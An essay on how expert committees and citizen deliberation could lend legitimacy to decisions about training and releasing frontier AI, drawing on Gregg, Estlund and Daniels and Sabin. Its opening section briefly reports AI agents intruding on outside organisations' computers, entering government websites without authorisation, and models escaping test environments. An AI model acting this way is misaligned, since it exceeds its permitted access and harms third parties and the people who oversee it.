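# Public deliberation and expert committees in decisions on high-risk AI

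## Which AI decisions are at issue, and who takes them now

Expert committees and public deliberation both give people other than the decision-maker a part in a decision. A health ministry ruling on a new genetic technique may appoint scientists and doctors to advise it, and may also ask a group of ordinary residents to study the matter over several weekends and report what they think. Bioethicists have long argued about what each can contribute, and the political theorist Benjamin Gregg has proposed pairing them. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in the same idea because a few companies now make decisions that may affect people who never used the product or agreed to the risk.

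The decisions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. A user might use such a system to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or the system might act outside its developer's control, as some systems already have. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on the computers of outside organisations, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Those organisations had no say in whether the developers ran the agents.

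### Training, release, thresholds and pauses

A developer builds a frontier model in stages and can stop at any of them. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not gone far enough by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

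Developers decide separately whether to release a model. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released that month. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had continued to update its top models in the preceding months (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

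Before releasing a newly trained model, an AI company decides whether to use it internally for research that will make the next model more capable, a decision outsiders rarely notice. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" in this way, a rule that *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. The rule is meant to slow the approach of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

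Someone also has to decide in advance where the stopping points are. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it would set these partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would make the first depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A developer may also call a pause after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did in September after its agents entered government websites without authorisation.

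Engineers can measure how often a model breaks out of its test environment, but not what rate is acceptable. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than a billion dollars of damage, or death or serious injury to more than fifty people (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Computer science cannot determine that the threshold should be fifty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) points out that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

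Caution can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a long pause will also lead to deaths, and the people affected will not have been consulted either.

### Who decides in December 2026

Developers currently make most decisions about high-risk AI. The leading ones have written their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it intends to have in place before continuing to develop or deploy a model. The company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold in its framework, and it can revise the framework.

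Outsiders can check little of this. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the original training date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The blogger grants that the delay is probably real, since the company had mentioned it in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The complaint is more about control than honesty, and it seems right. Anthropic has given some outside observers access. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. That information is useful to the public, but it does not give anyone outside the company the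 power to stop a training run.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee all of this. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, observes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also building an industry body to coordinate testing before release. They have modelled it on the self-regulator of American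 stockbrokers, but Austin objects that the stockbrokers' body works because a federal agency oversees it, which is not true of the AI body.

The US government has sent mixed signals. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for official scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In September, Austin writes, he threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. But his adviser David Sacks told them they were free to do so, according to an opinion piece in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans. In October the president set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days and to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. This may bring in a wider range of views,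 but it does not give those groups a defined part in any decision to train or release a model.

There is little binding law, but it is growing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, and in serious cases it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover listed uses such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, though many bills have been proposed. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For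 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats take over both chambers in January and that one of the bill's authors is already reworking it. Anthropic's draft is narrower, since only the Commerce Department could act and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

On 30 November both companies published ideas for what should come next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation built on risk assessment, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Regulators could block training as well as release, and a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values for these thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how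 capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei looks to the law and OpenAI to agreement among the developers, and OpenAI leaves open who would verify compliance. Altman himself wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become, but he did not say how society would do it.

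### What the polls show

The public has arguably already given its view in opinion polls. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 on the pace of AI in the United States. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast, or who wanted companies to slow down or stop, ran from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
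| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
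| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |

Every poll found a majority, including a majority of Republicans in three of the four polls with party figures. The exception was CBS, with 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats. The size of the overall majority is less clear. CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, about a week apart, but their totals differ by 22 points. News may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI announced its pause around that time, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac attached a condition to stopping and slowing down, "until their safety can be evaluated", and a person who would reject an open-ended halt could easily accept one that ends with a safety test.

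A considered judgement is a view that someone holds after hearing the evidence, listening to people who disagree and considering the drawbacks of the preferred option. Polls don't require respondents to do any of this, and pollsters can't tell whether they have. None of these five questions concerned a particular decision, either. A developer could learn from them that most Americans would like it to go slower, but not whether they would think a six-week delay was enough or what they would give up for a six-month one. Another Quinnipiac question came closer to posing a trade-off. Austin reports that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but that phrase doesn't specify how long the delay would be. People might give much the same answers after a month of study, but the polls can't show whether they would.

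Elections, unlike polls, confer authority. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll after the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A statute from the new Congress would have a better claim to bind everyone than any company's framework, but someone would still have to make the particular decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to judge when a risk is catastrophic and imminent, and would need a defensible way to do so.

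### Legitimacy, committees and panels

People use the word "legitimacy" for two things, and a decision can have either without the other. A decision has procedural legitimacy if it is binding because of how people reached it, whether or not it is right. A referee's penalty counts even when the replay shows a mistake, because both teams entered the match under rules that let the referee decide. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a decision as rightly made, which surveys and experiments can measure.

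Even at 77%, the polls could show at most that a slowdown would be popular, not that Anthropic or OpenAI has the right to decide its length for everyone. The same caution applies to much of the case for public involvement. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) describes a crisis of legitimacy, citing falling trust in the federal government and technology executives. As a remedy, he points to Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, then digital minister, credited new forms of public participation with helping to raise citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Other events in those six years may also have contributed. But even if participation caused the entire rise, the figures would be evidence about perceived legitimacy, and the right to decide would need a separate argument.

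The law largely supports a developer who claims the right to release a model without asking the public, on the grounds that the model is its property and companies launch other products this way every day. But this is a weaker defence when a failure would harm strangers than when the risk falls on customers who can choose not to use the product. Makers of other dangerous products also have to follow compulsory rules. Amodei himself draws the comparison with aircraft and medicines when he argues that self-regulation is not enough.

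An expert committee is a body appointed to advise on a decision because of its members' knowledge. Many hospitals, for example, have a committee of doctors and pharmacists to advise on which medicines to stock, because they know things about side effects and doses that the hospital's managers don't. Experts may still disagree, and in AI the disagreements are deep. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and he would pause research as soon as possible. If both men sat on a committee, pooling their knowledge would not be enough to produce a single answer.

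Public deliberation is structured discussion in which lay people hear evidence, exchange reasons and form a considered judgement. For example, parents deciding whether to back the closure of a village school would be deliberating, rather than just being polled, if they first heard from the surveyor about the roof and the council about the budget, asked questions, and debated the closure with parents who disagreed.

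Since whole populations cannot meet in this way, organisers often convene a citizens' panel. This is a group of lay people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, that deliberates and reports. A town might draw forty residents at random, give them three weekends with traffic engineers and shopkeepers, and ask them whether to close the high street to cars. These residents have time and evidence that poll respondents lack, but their weakness is that the rest of the town did not choose them and did not take part in the discussions. A large panel is called a citizens' assembly, and a few American panels and assemblies have already considered AI.

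A combined procedure gives both an expert committee and public deliberation a defined role in one decision process. Rose suggests that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out the implementation. These roles may be hard to separate, because a threshold such as fifty casualties is both a value judgment and a technical specification. When companies decide at their own discretion whether to train or release a model, the people at risk have no part in the decision. Polls reach a sample of those people but don't give them the means to judge a particular case. The question is whether experts and deliberating citizens can together supply what company discretion and polls each lack, so that someone who bears the risk and would have decided differently still has reason to accept the decision as binding.

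## Gregg's argument for legitimate rather than correct decisions

Gregg (2022), in *Political Bioethics*, tries to explain why people who lose a vote sometimes have good reason to accept the result. His main example is germline gene editing, which alters an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, reportedly to protect them against HIV. The authorities jailed him, and public attention moved on after a flurry of news stories. Evans (2022), in *Creating Human Nature*, an article about Gregg's book of the same name, calls this a familiar pattern in which nobody has a good process for asking the right questions, so a government settles the matter by force.

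The technique could do a lot of good. Gregg cites an estimate by the bioethicists Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu that about 6% of babies have a serious birth defect with a genetic or partly genetic cause. For some couples, editing would be the only way to avoid passing on a disorder caused by a single gene. Doctors can already screen embryos and choose a healthy one, but screening does not work well enough against diseases that involve many genes (diabetes involves at least 44). Editing could change several genes at once. It could also cause unforeseen harm, because scientists only partly understand how genes interact with each other and with the environment. The person harmed could not have consented to the risk.

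Better science would reduce that uncertainty but would not settle other disputes. Gyngell and his colleagues doubt that an embryo can suffer a morally significant harm, since it has no experiences or desires. The Catholic Church considers an embryo vulnerable to almost any intervention. People also disagree about where treating a disease ends and enhancing a healthy person begins, and about whether it matters that only some parents could afford the procedure.

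### Four premises

Gregg's argument, which he confines to decisions within one country, comes down to four premises:

1. People disagree about values in bioethics, and their views do not converge.
2. Society still needs a decision that binds everyone.
3. People who disagree about the substance can agree on a procedure.
4. A fair procedure passes its legitimacy on to its result.

If all four are true, a law on germline editing can bind the people who opposed it, even though nobody can show that the law is correct.

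Scientists assume that a question such as whether an edit reached the intended gene has one answer for everybody, and that debate will eventually converge on it. Debates about the embryo have not converged. Gregg writes that this does not show there is no moral truth, only that "we have not been able to recognize it". In *Introduction*, the opening of his book, Gregg (2022) makes the stronger claim that intractable moral questions of this kind cannot have correct answers. His argument depends only on the weaker claim. If nobody can demonstrate what moral standing an embryo has, legislators cannot settle the law by appealing to the answer, even if one exists.

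They cannot avoid the question by waiting, either, because passing no law is also a policy. It lets clinics and the parents who can pay them decide between themselves which edits to make, and everyone else has to live with those decisions.

Gregg's answer is proceduralism, the view that a rule is acceptable if it comes from an acceptable method. The losers can regard the decision as legitimate, continue to argue against it and perhaps win next time. This is a consolation in most of politics, but a weaker one here. A later parliament can repeal a law that permits gene editing, but it cannot undo the changes that children have already inherited. Repealing a ban likewise cannot help a child who was born with a fatal disease while the ban was in force. People who expect such losses have more reason to ask what the procedure offers them besides another chance to vote.

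### Thin and thick norms

Gregg distinguishes thin norms from thick ones to explain how people can share a procedure when they share little else. Thick norms are convictions, such as the belief that an embryo deserves protection. Thin norms are rules of procedure that people with different convictions can share. In *Proceduralism Reconceived*, Gregg (2002) treats this as a difference in how much moral content people share, which is less for thin norms than for thick ones. A thin norm need not be abstract, vague or uncontroversial.

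Gregg gives voting and freedom of religion as examples. The parties in an election have thick commitments, but in a fair system the count establishes which of them has the most votes without influencing the answer. A state that imposed one faith would violate the convictions of believers in every other. By guaranteeing the freedom of every faith, a state favours none of them and lets people who think each other badly mistaken live side by side.

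Germline editing is closer to the election than to religious freedom, under which no faith has to win. A legislature could similarly let each couple choose whether to edit, but people who believe that editing wrongs the embryo would then lose, just as couples who want to edit would lose under a ban. One side's convictions will therefore shape the law, and Gregg accepts that a thin procedure can have thick outcomes in this way.

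Gregg says that a thin procedure is not a neutral one. People who accept the procedure take on an obligation to respect results they may dislike. The procedure also includes norms of fairness about who may take part, under what conditions and how sincerely. In the 2002 article Gregg adds the schooling and welfare that people need to take part as equals, and he says that the procedure filters out belief systems that reject equality. He also recalls his argument that "one person, one vote" can be unfair in practice, so people have to agree on more than how to count votes before they can judge whether a vote was fair. For example, where most voters are white and officials draw electoral districts without regard to race, black residents may never be able to elect a representative of their own.

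The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, would go further than Gregg. He argues that procedural and substantive values are inseparable, so if people with opposed moral views can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some substantive principles of justice. He counts religious liberty as a substantive principle, while Gregg uses it as one of two examples of a thin norm. Cohen's claim is conditional, and he notes that a nihilist could accept it and conclude that people will agree on neither procedures nor substantive principles.

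Cohen seems right that Gregg's procedure depends on substantive values, and Gregg partly concedes this by building fairness and equality into the rules. But Gregg's argument can still hold, because people need to share fewer convictions to accept the procedure than to agree on the law itself. A Catholic bishop and a geneticist, for example, may both believe that every citizen deserves an equal hearing even if they disagree about embryos.

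### Five supports

Gregg uses the term "majoritarian proceduralism" for his pairing of an expert committee with public deliberation, and he gives five arguments that this procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. For example, 60% of voters in a country that uses it might choose to allow gene editing against fatal childhood diseases and forbid it for anything else.

Gregg argues that the procedure can be fair to all members of society even though it rejects some of their views. It may discount grounds that are unreasonable because of ignorance, stupidity, unfairness or bad faith. For example, a citizen who wanted to reserve the treatment for one race could not complain of unfairness if other citizens disregarded the proposal.

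A fair procedure may still produce a foolish law, so Gregg adds that the procedure should aim at wise outcomes. He means decisions that draw on informed and discerning deliberation, including a range of expert opinion. The citizens in the example should know how often gene editing damages other genes before they decide which diseases justify the risk.

The third support, liberal justification, means respecting all participants and viewpoints as much as possible. Gregg does not require a result that no one could reasonably object to, because there probably isn't one. But he thinks anyone who believes in procedural legitimacy must believe that reasonable people can agree on at least one basis for it.

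Majority rule follows from the same difficulty. The 40% may have reasonable objections, and the majority should take these seriously without treating them as a veto. If one reasonable objection were enough to defeat a decision, nobody could justify any decision. Even a complete ban would fail, since couples who carry a fatal disease could reasonably object to it. Gregg leaves open how large the majority should be and says that a full defence of majority rule is beyond the scope of his article.

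Finally, a society has to be willing to sort acceptable from unacceptable disagreement, even when both kinds are reasonable. Gregg admits he has no principle for doing this. He thinks the best a society can do is to combine committees with public deliberation, which brings in more people and a wider range of views and should increase the participants' respect for the result. If he is right, the combination will raise perceived legitimacy, but that alone would not oblige the 40% to obey.

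### What a majority may not decide

Gregg writes that a liberal democracy cannot hold a referendum on some matters, including slavery and using one person as an instrument for another's purposes, for example by taking their organs. He would also protect the legal equality and civil rights of minorities, and society's general welfare, from majorities that threaten them. Where a fair decision would force some groups to act against their convictions, he would leave loopholes so that at least some of them can keep their moral integrity. A loophole might excuse a doctor with religious objections from editing embryos.

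Germline editing shows how hard these limits are to apply. Scientists who want to make the technique safe may have to experiment on embryos that will never become children. People who believe an embryo is a person will say that this uses one individual for the benefit of others, so by Gregg's own rule no majority may approve it, while people who believe it is a cluster of cells will see nothing to exclude. A society would have to settle this disagreement before it could decide whether a vote was allowed, even though the vote was supposed to make settling it unnecessary.

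The opposite danger is that a majority will go too far in promoting genetic health. Farrelly (2023), in *Creating Human Nature*, a review of Gregg's book, asks whether a majority could require genetic testing of all prospective parents, to discourage carriers of conditions such as Fragile X syndrome from having children naturally. Gregg's book asserts a human right to parental choice in the genetic selection of embryos, which may answer this question. But that right is a substantive moral commitment, and Farrelly sees a tension between such commitments and a theory that leaves the answers to a procedure.

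Evans reports that the project does not depend on Gregg's own answers prevailing. That is a fair defence of the opinions he would bring to the debate as one citizen among others, such as his view that engineering embryos to prevent severe cognitive disability may be justified. It works less well for rights that limit what other citizens may decide. Those rights protect people only if they prevail, so Gregg needs to argue for them as he would for any other moral claim.

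### The coin toss

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) objects to theories that rest democracy on fairness. If fairness is what matters, he argues, we could flip a coin instead of voting. This would be much cheaper than an election, and everyone would be equally unable to change the outcome. Yet hardly anyone would feel bound by laws made this way, so people must expect something from democracy besides fairness.

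Adding deliberation does not remove the difficulty. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund describes a "post-deliberative coin flip", in which people discuss a question at length and then choose at random among the options that still have support. Suppose a hundred citizens study germline editing for several weekends. Ninety come to favour licensed use against fatal diseases, six want a complete ban and four would permit anything. An official then draws one of the three proposals from a hat. Everyone has been heard, and each proposal has the same chance of being chosen, however few people support it. If fairness were all that mattered, the draw would be as good as a vote.

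A defender of voting could reasonably reply that a vote, unlike a random draw, picks what most people think best, and that this requires no theory of moral truth. But this reply doesn't justify the weekends of study, because a vote on the first morning would also have picked what most people thought best at the time. Anyone who insists on deliberation presumably expects it to improve the decision.

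Estlund makes that expectation part of his theory, epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge). On this view, a democratic decision is legitimate if the procedure behind it is fair and has some tendency to produce good decisions. The procedure must do this better than chance, and better than any rival procedure that people could justify to all reasonable citizens. A legitimate decision may still be wrong.

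Gregg's model is the jury. After a proper trial, a jailer may not release a convicted prisoner whom he believes to be innocent, even if he is right. The verdict would not bind him if the court had picked it at random. Its authority comes partly from the evidence, cross-examination and discussion that make juries more likely to convict the guilty than the innocent.

Estlund does not claim that a decision is legitimate only if it is correct, a position he attributes to Rousseau. Rousseau's theory requires outvoted citizens to conclude that they were mistaken, whereas Estlund's allows an opponent of germline editing to obey the law and still believe that it is wrong. Estlund also rejects giving power to whoever knows most, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people probably have better moral judgement than others, but argues that they cannot rule on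 that basis if reasonable people dispute their superiority.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, sketches why a procedure that beats chance should create obligations. If a society without courts were offered a decent jury system, its members would be wrong to refuse consent. He argues that people cannot escape an authority by wrongly refusing it, so the system would also have authority over those who refused. He thinks the same is true of democracy. A critic could accept the argument for juries but doubt that it extends to democracy, since everyone needs some way to deal with crime but not everyone needs a law that permits editing.

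Estlund claims only that the procedure has a modest advantage over chance, and he admits that he has no decisive proof that voting does better than letting one randomly chosen citizen decide. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is somewhat more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Estlund doesn't rely on this theorem because voters influence one another to an unknown degree, many questions have more than two possible answers, and an outvoted citizen can doubt that the other voters were better than chance.

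### What makes an outcome wise

Gregg largely accepts the point about the coin. He agrees that a lottery might be fairer than majority rule, because it favours no one, and that fairness alone does not make an outcome legitimate, so he requires wise outcomes as well. But he says there is no independent standard for measuring a procedure's epistemic value. He rejects both pure procedure and theories that require correctness, and he invites readers to compare Estlund's alternative but does not adopt it.

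It is hard to see how Gregg can hold both positions. Estlund had already considered a theory that values deliberation for recognising good reasons but makes no claim about the quality of the results, and he argues that it is untenable. If citizens recognise that one reason for permitting editing is better than another, it must be better by some standard that their discussion did not create. A procedure that gives better reasons more influence will then tend to produce results that meet that standard. The standard only has to be independent of the particular procedure whose result people are judging, and need not be free-floating or beyond human thought.

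Gregg himself uses such a standard. In 1997 the European Parliament condemned human cloning because, it said, everyone has a right to their own genetic identity. Gregg calls this a poor form of politics because it rests on a misunderstanding of genetics. Identical twins are natural clones, and nobody thinks their existence violates their rights. He can see the mistake without knowing how the members voted. Similarly, an assembly that approved germline editing because it believed children could not inherit the changes would have decided unwisely, however fair the discussion.

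One part of wisdom is getting the facts right, which can be checked independently. The harder part is the moral judgement that remains when everyone has the facts. If Gregg equated a wise decision with an informed one, a well-informed assembly could just as well choose at random. It would be better for him to claim, as Estlund does, that good deliberation does somewhat better than chance on moral questions too. His first premise allows this, since he never rules out that some answers are better than others.

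Gregg would then have to give the losers some reason to believe the claim, and he could not adopt Estlund's reasons unchanged. Estlund suggests several conditions that might make deliberation reliable, including that participants are sincere, have varied life experience and judge arguments fairly whoever makes them. Gregg can accept these. But Estlund also suggests that participants should share a conception of justice, and Gregg's argument starts from the fact that people often don't. He would have to show that deliberation helps even without a shared conception, perhaps because it exposes factual errors and inconsistencies, or makes people consider interests they had overlooked.

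### Who counts as unreasonable

Gregg's account of fairness depends on discounting unreasonable views, so it matters a great deal who decides which views are unreasonable. Gregg concedes that stupidity, unfairness and bad faith are not self-evident, and that people always judge them by one understanding of reason or another. He adds that no proper account of reasonableness can reassure a society that it is rejecting only the right objections. This leaves the minority vulnerable to the majority's judgment. A majority that favours germline editing could dismiss religious objections as ignorant, and one that opposes it could accuse scientists of bad faith because they hope to profit.

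Gregg says that his procedure does not weight reasonable and unreasonable votes equally. A citizen whose argument is discounted can offer another, but discounting a citizen's vote takes away part of their share in the decision. It would also be difficult, because a ballot shows what people want but not why. A safer arrangement would let participants criticise bad arguments as severely as they like during the discussion and then count every vote equally.

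Estlund has a similar problem, since he also disqualifies some points of view, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others, without giving a complete list. But he uses the distinction for a different purpose, to determine whose objections can defeat a justification of the whole system. He also sees the danger in ranking people by competence, since any test of moral competence will be as controversial as a supposed expert's claims. It would be harder for a majority to abuse a short list limited to people who deny others' equal standing than to abuse Gregg's terms "ignorance" and "stupidity".

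Even a short list leaves some people with little reason to accept the result. Someone who opposes germline editing because of a revealed religious truth may wish others no harm and have listened to every expert, yet still be unable to treat that truth as one opinion among many. Gregg acknowledges that his procedure will not appeal to such people, and that at such points "its fairness is compromised". He still holds that the decision binds them. He can offer them an exemption where possible, but a doctor's right to refuse to edit embryos does not help someone who objects to anyone editing them.

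## Accountability for reasonableness: four conditions for a fair process

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin also wanted to give losers a reason to accept a decision, in their case patients who are refused treatment. No health service can pay for every treatment that might help. If it pays to give a few cancer patients some extra weeks, it has less to spend on hip operations or psychiatric care, and if it refuses, the cancer patients lose their last chance. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces the scheme to a 1997 article in which Daniels and Sabin discussed a "legitimacy problem for insurers". AI developers have a similar legitimacy problem.

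### Why principles were not enough

Daniels already had a theory of justice in health. He argues that because illness narrows the range of lives open to a person, a society that owes its members fair equality of opportunity (a principle he takes from John Rawls) also owes them health care. This theory rules out some policies, such as refusing treatment because of race, but leaves many hard choices open. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid gives the example of an expensive new high-dose chemotherapy for advanced cancer that adds two months of life in roughly 60% of patients who have no other options. Some people would save the money for treatments that do more good, while others would give desperate patients a chance, and both sides can appeal to equality of opportunity.

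*If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano 2017) explains that Daniels lists two more conflicts of this kind. One is over how far to favour the sickest when the same money would produce more health elsewhere. The other is over when modest benefits to many people should outweigh large benefits to a few.

Daniels reports in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that several countries set up national commissions to write principles for these choices, but the principles were too general and unclear to use. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* (2009) points out that if legitimacy depends on everyone's consent, and citizens share no single principle for choosing between groups of patients, a legitimate allocation looks almost unattainable. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for agreement on how to decide.

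### The four conditions

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update of the scheme, name four conditions. In the fuller wording that Rid and Badano take from Daniels's later work, they come to this:

1. Publicity: decisions that limit care, and the reasons for them, must be publicly accessible.
2. Relevance: the reasons must reasonably explain how the organisation tries to get value for money while meeting the different health needs of the people it serves. They do so if they appeal to considerations that fair-minded people, who want terms of cooperation they can justify to each other, accept as relevant.
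3. Revision and appeal: there must be ways to challenge a decision, resolve disputes and revise the decision in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Daniels defends publicity by arguing that nobody should have to accept a decision affecting their well-being without knowing the reasons for it. Publicity also makes it harder to treat similar patients differently without anyone noticing. The relevance condition excludes reasons unrelated to meeting health needs fairly. Appeals let patients and doctors point out what the decision-makers missed, such as a group of patients who respond unusually well to a treatment. Without enforcement, an organisation could drop any of the other three conditions when it became inconvenient.

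Daniels and Sabin do not expect everyone to agree, and they allow the decision-makers to vote if disagreement persists. A patient who loses can still call the decision reasonable in a limited sense. Nyrup (2021) explains in *From General Principles to Procedural Values* that this means the decision-makers considered the right kinds of things, even if they weighed them badly.

### A cancer drug at NICE

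England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service must fund. Daniels and Sabin report that their scheme helped shape NICE's thinking about social values, and Badano notes that Daniels usually presents NICE as a success. Suppose that the chemotherapy in Rid's example came before one of NICE's appraisal committees, whose members include clinicians, health economists and lay people.

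The committee would first ask how much the treatment benefits patients. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine length of life with its quality. A gain of two months for 60% of patients averages 1.2 months, or a tenth of a year, per patient treated. If patients' quality of life in that time is half that of full health, the gain is 0.05 QALYs. At an invented extra cost of £20,000 per patient, the NHS would pay £400,000 per QALY.

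Cost-effectiveness matters most at NICE, but other considerations can count once a treatment looks too expensive. When Badano described the system in 2017, these included the severity of the disease, benefits at the end of life, innovation and the claims of children and disadvantaged groups. The worse the treatment's value for money, the stronger these considerations had to be, and if its value fell below a certain level, they had to be exceptionally strong. The committee could therefore cite the patients' short life expectancy in favour of the chemotherapy and still refuse it. A wish to please the manufacturer would fail the relevance test, so the committee could not cite it as a reason.

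Lay people could once also take part through NICE's Citizens Council, which advised on general values and left individual drugs to the appraisal committees. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) gives the Council as an example of an institutionalised citizens' assembly. Its members might have discussed how much the severity of an illness should count, but they would not have ruled on this chemotherapy. In Daniels and Sabin's terms, the Council helped to identify relevant reasons.

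Under the publicity condition, the committee would publish its estimate and explain why the patients' situation did not justify the cost. A patient group could then appeal. If a later trial showed that patients with a particular mutation gained a year instead of two months, the committee could approve the drug for them alone. Enforcement would require somebody outside the committee, such as a court reviewing whether NICE had followed a fair procedure, to make sure the committee published its reasons and heard the appeal.

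### Moral premises in the relevance test

This example depends heavily on the relevance condition, and Rid finds that condition's definition circular. Relevant reasons are those that fair-minded people accept as relevant, and fair-minded people are those who look for reasons relevant to meeting health needs fairly. Daniels also describes fair-minded people as seeking mutually acceptable terms of cooperation, but both sides in the chemotherapy dispute already do that.

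To fix this, Rid suggests that a decision should pass the relevance test if it is consistent with fair equality of opportunity. Decision-makers would then use the procedure to choose among the options that passed. She calls this "constrained pure procedural justice". Unlike in roulette, where any result of an honest spin is fair, a discriminatory decision would fail the test however open the process was. The approach also differs from a criminal trial, where there is one right verdict that the court may miss.

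This reading makes the moral premise explicit, but people who reject the premise still need a reason to accept it. Daniels has the partial reply that rival theories of justice also give reasons to protect people's opportunities. A harder problem is that if the remaining options are equally just, officials could choose between them by flipping Estlund's coin. Hutton Ferris and Kniess make the related objection that, on Daniels's account, officials should invite citizens to deliberate only when the citizens cannot make the decision more just. It would be better to say that the known principles don't settle which option is best, but that further discussion might. Daniels can say this because he never rules out that philosophers will find more exact principles.

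Badano thinks the test also favours a particular view of fairness. If a reason is relevant when it bears on "value for money", cost-effectiveness has an advantage from the start. Suppose a health service can give one patient five more years or a hundred patients one more month each. The hundred gain more than eight years between them, so a service that considered only the total would choose them over the one patient. Following Rawls, Badano objects that this treats society as if it were a single person who could accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

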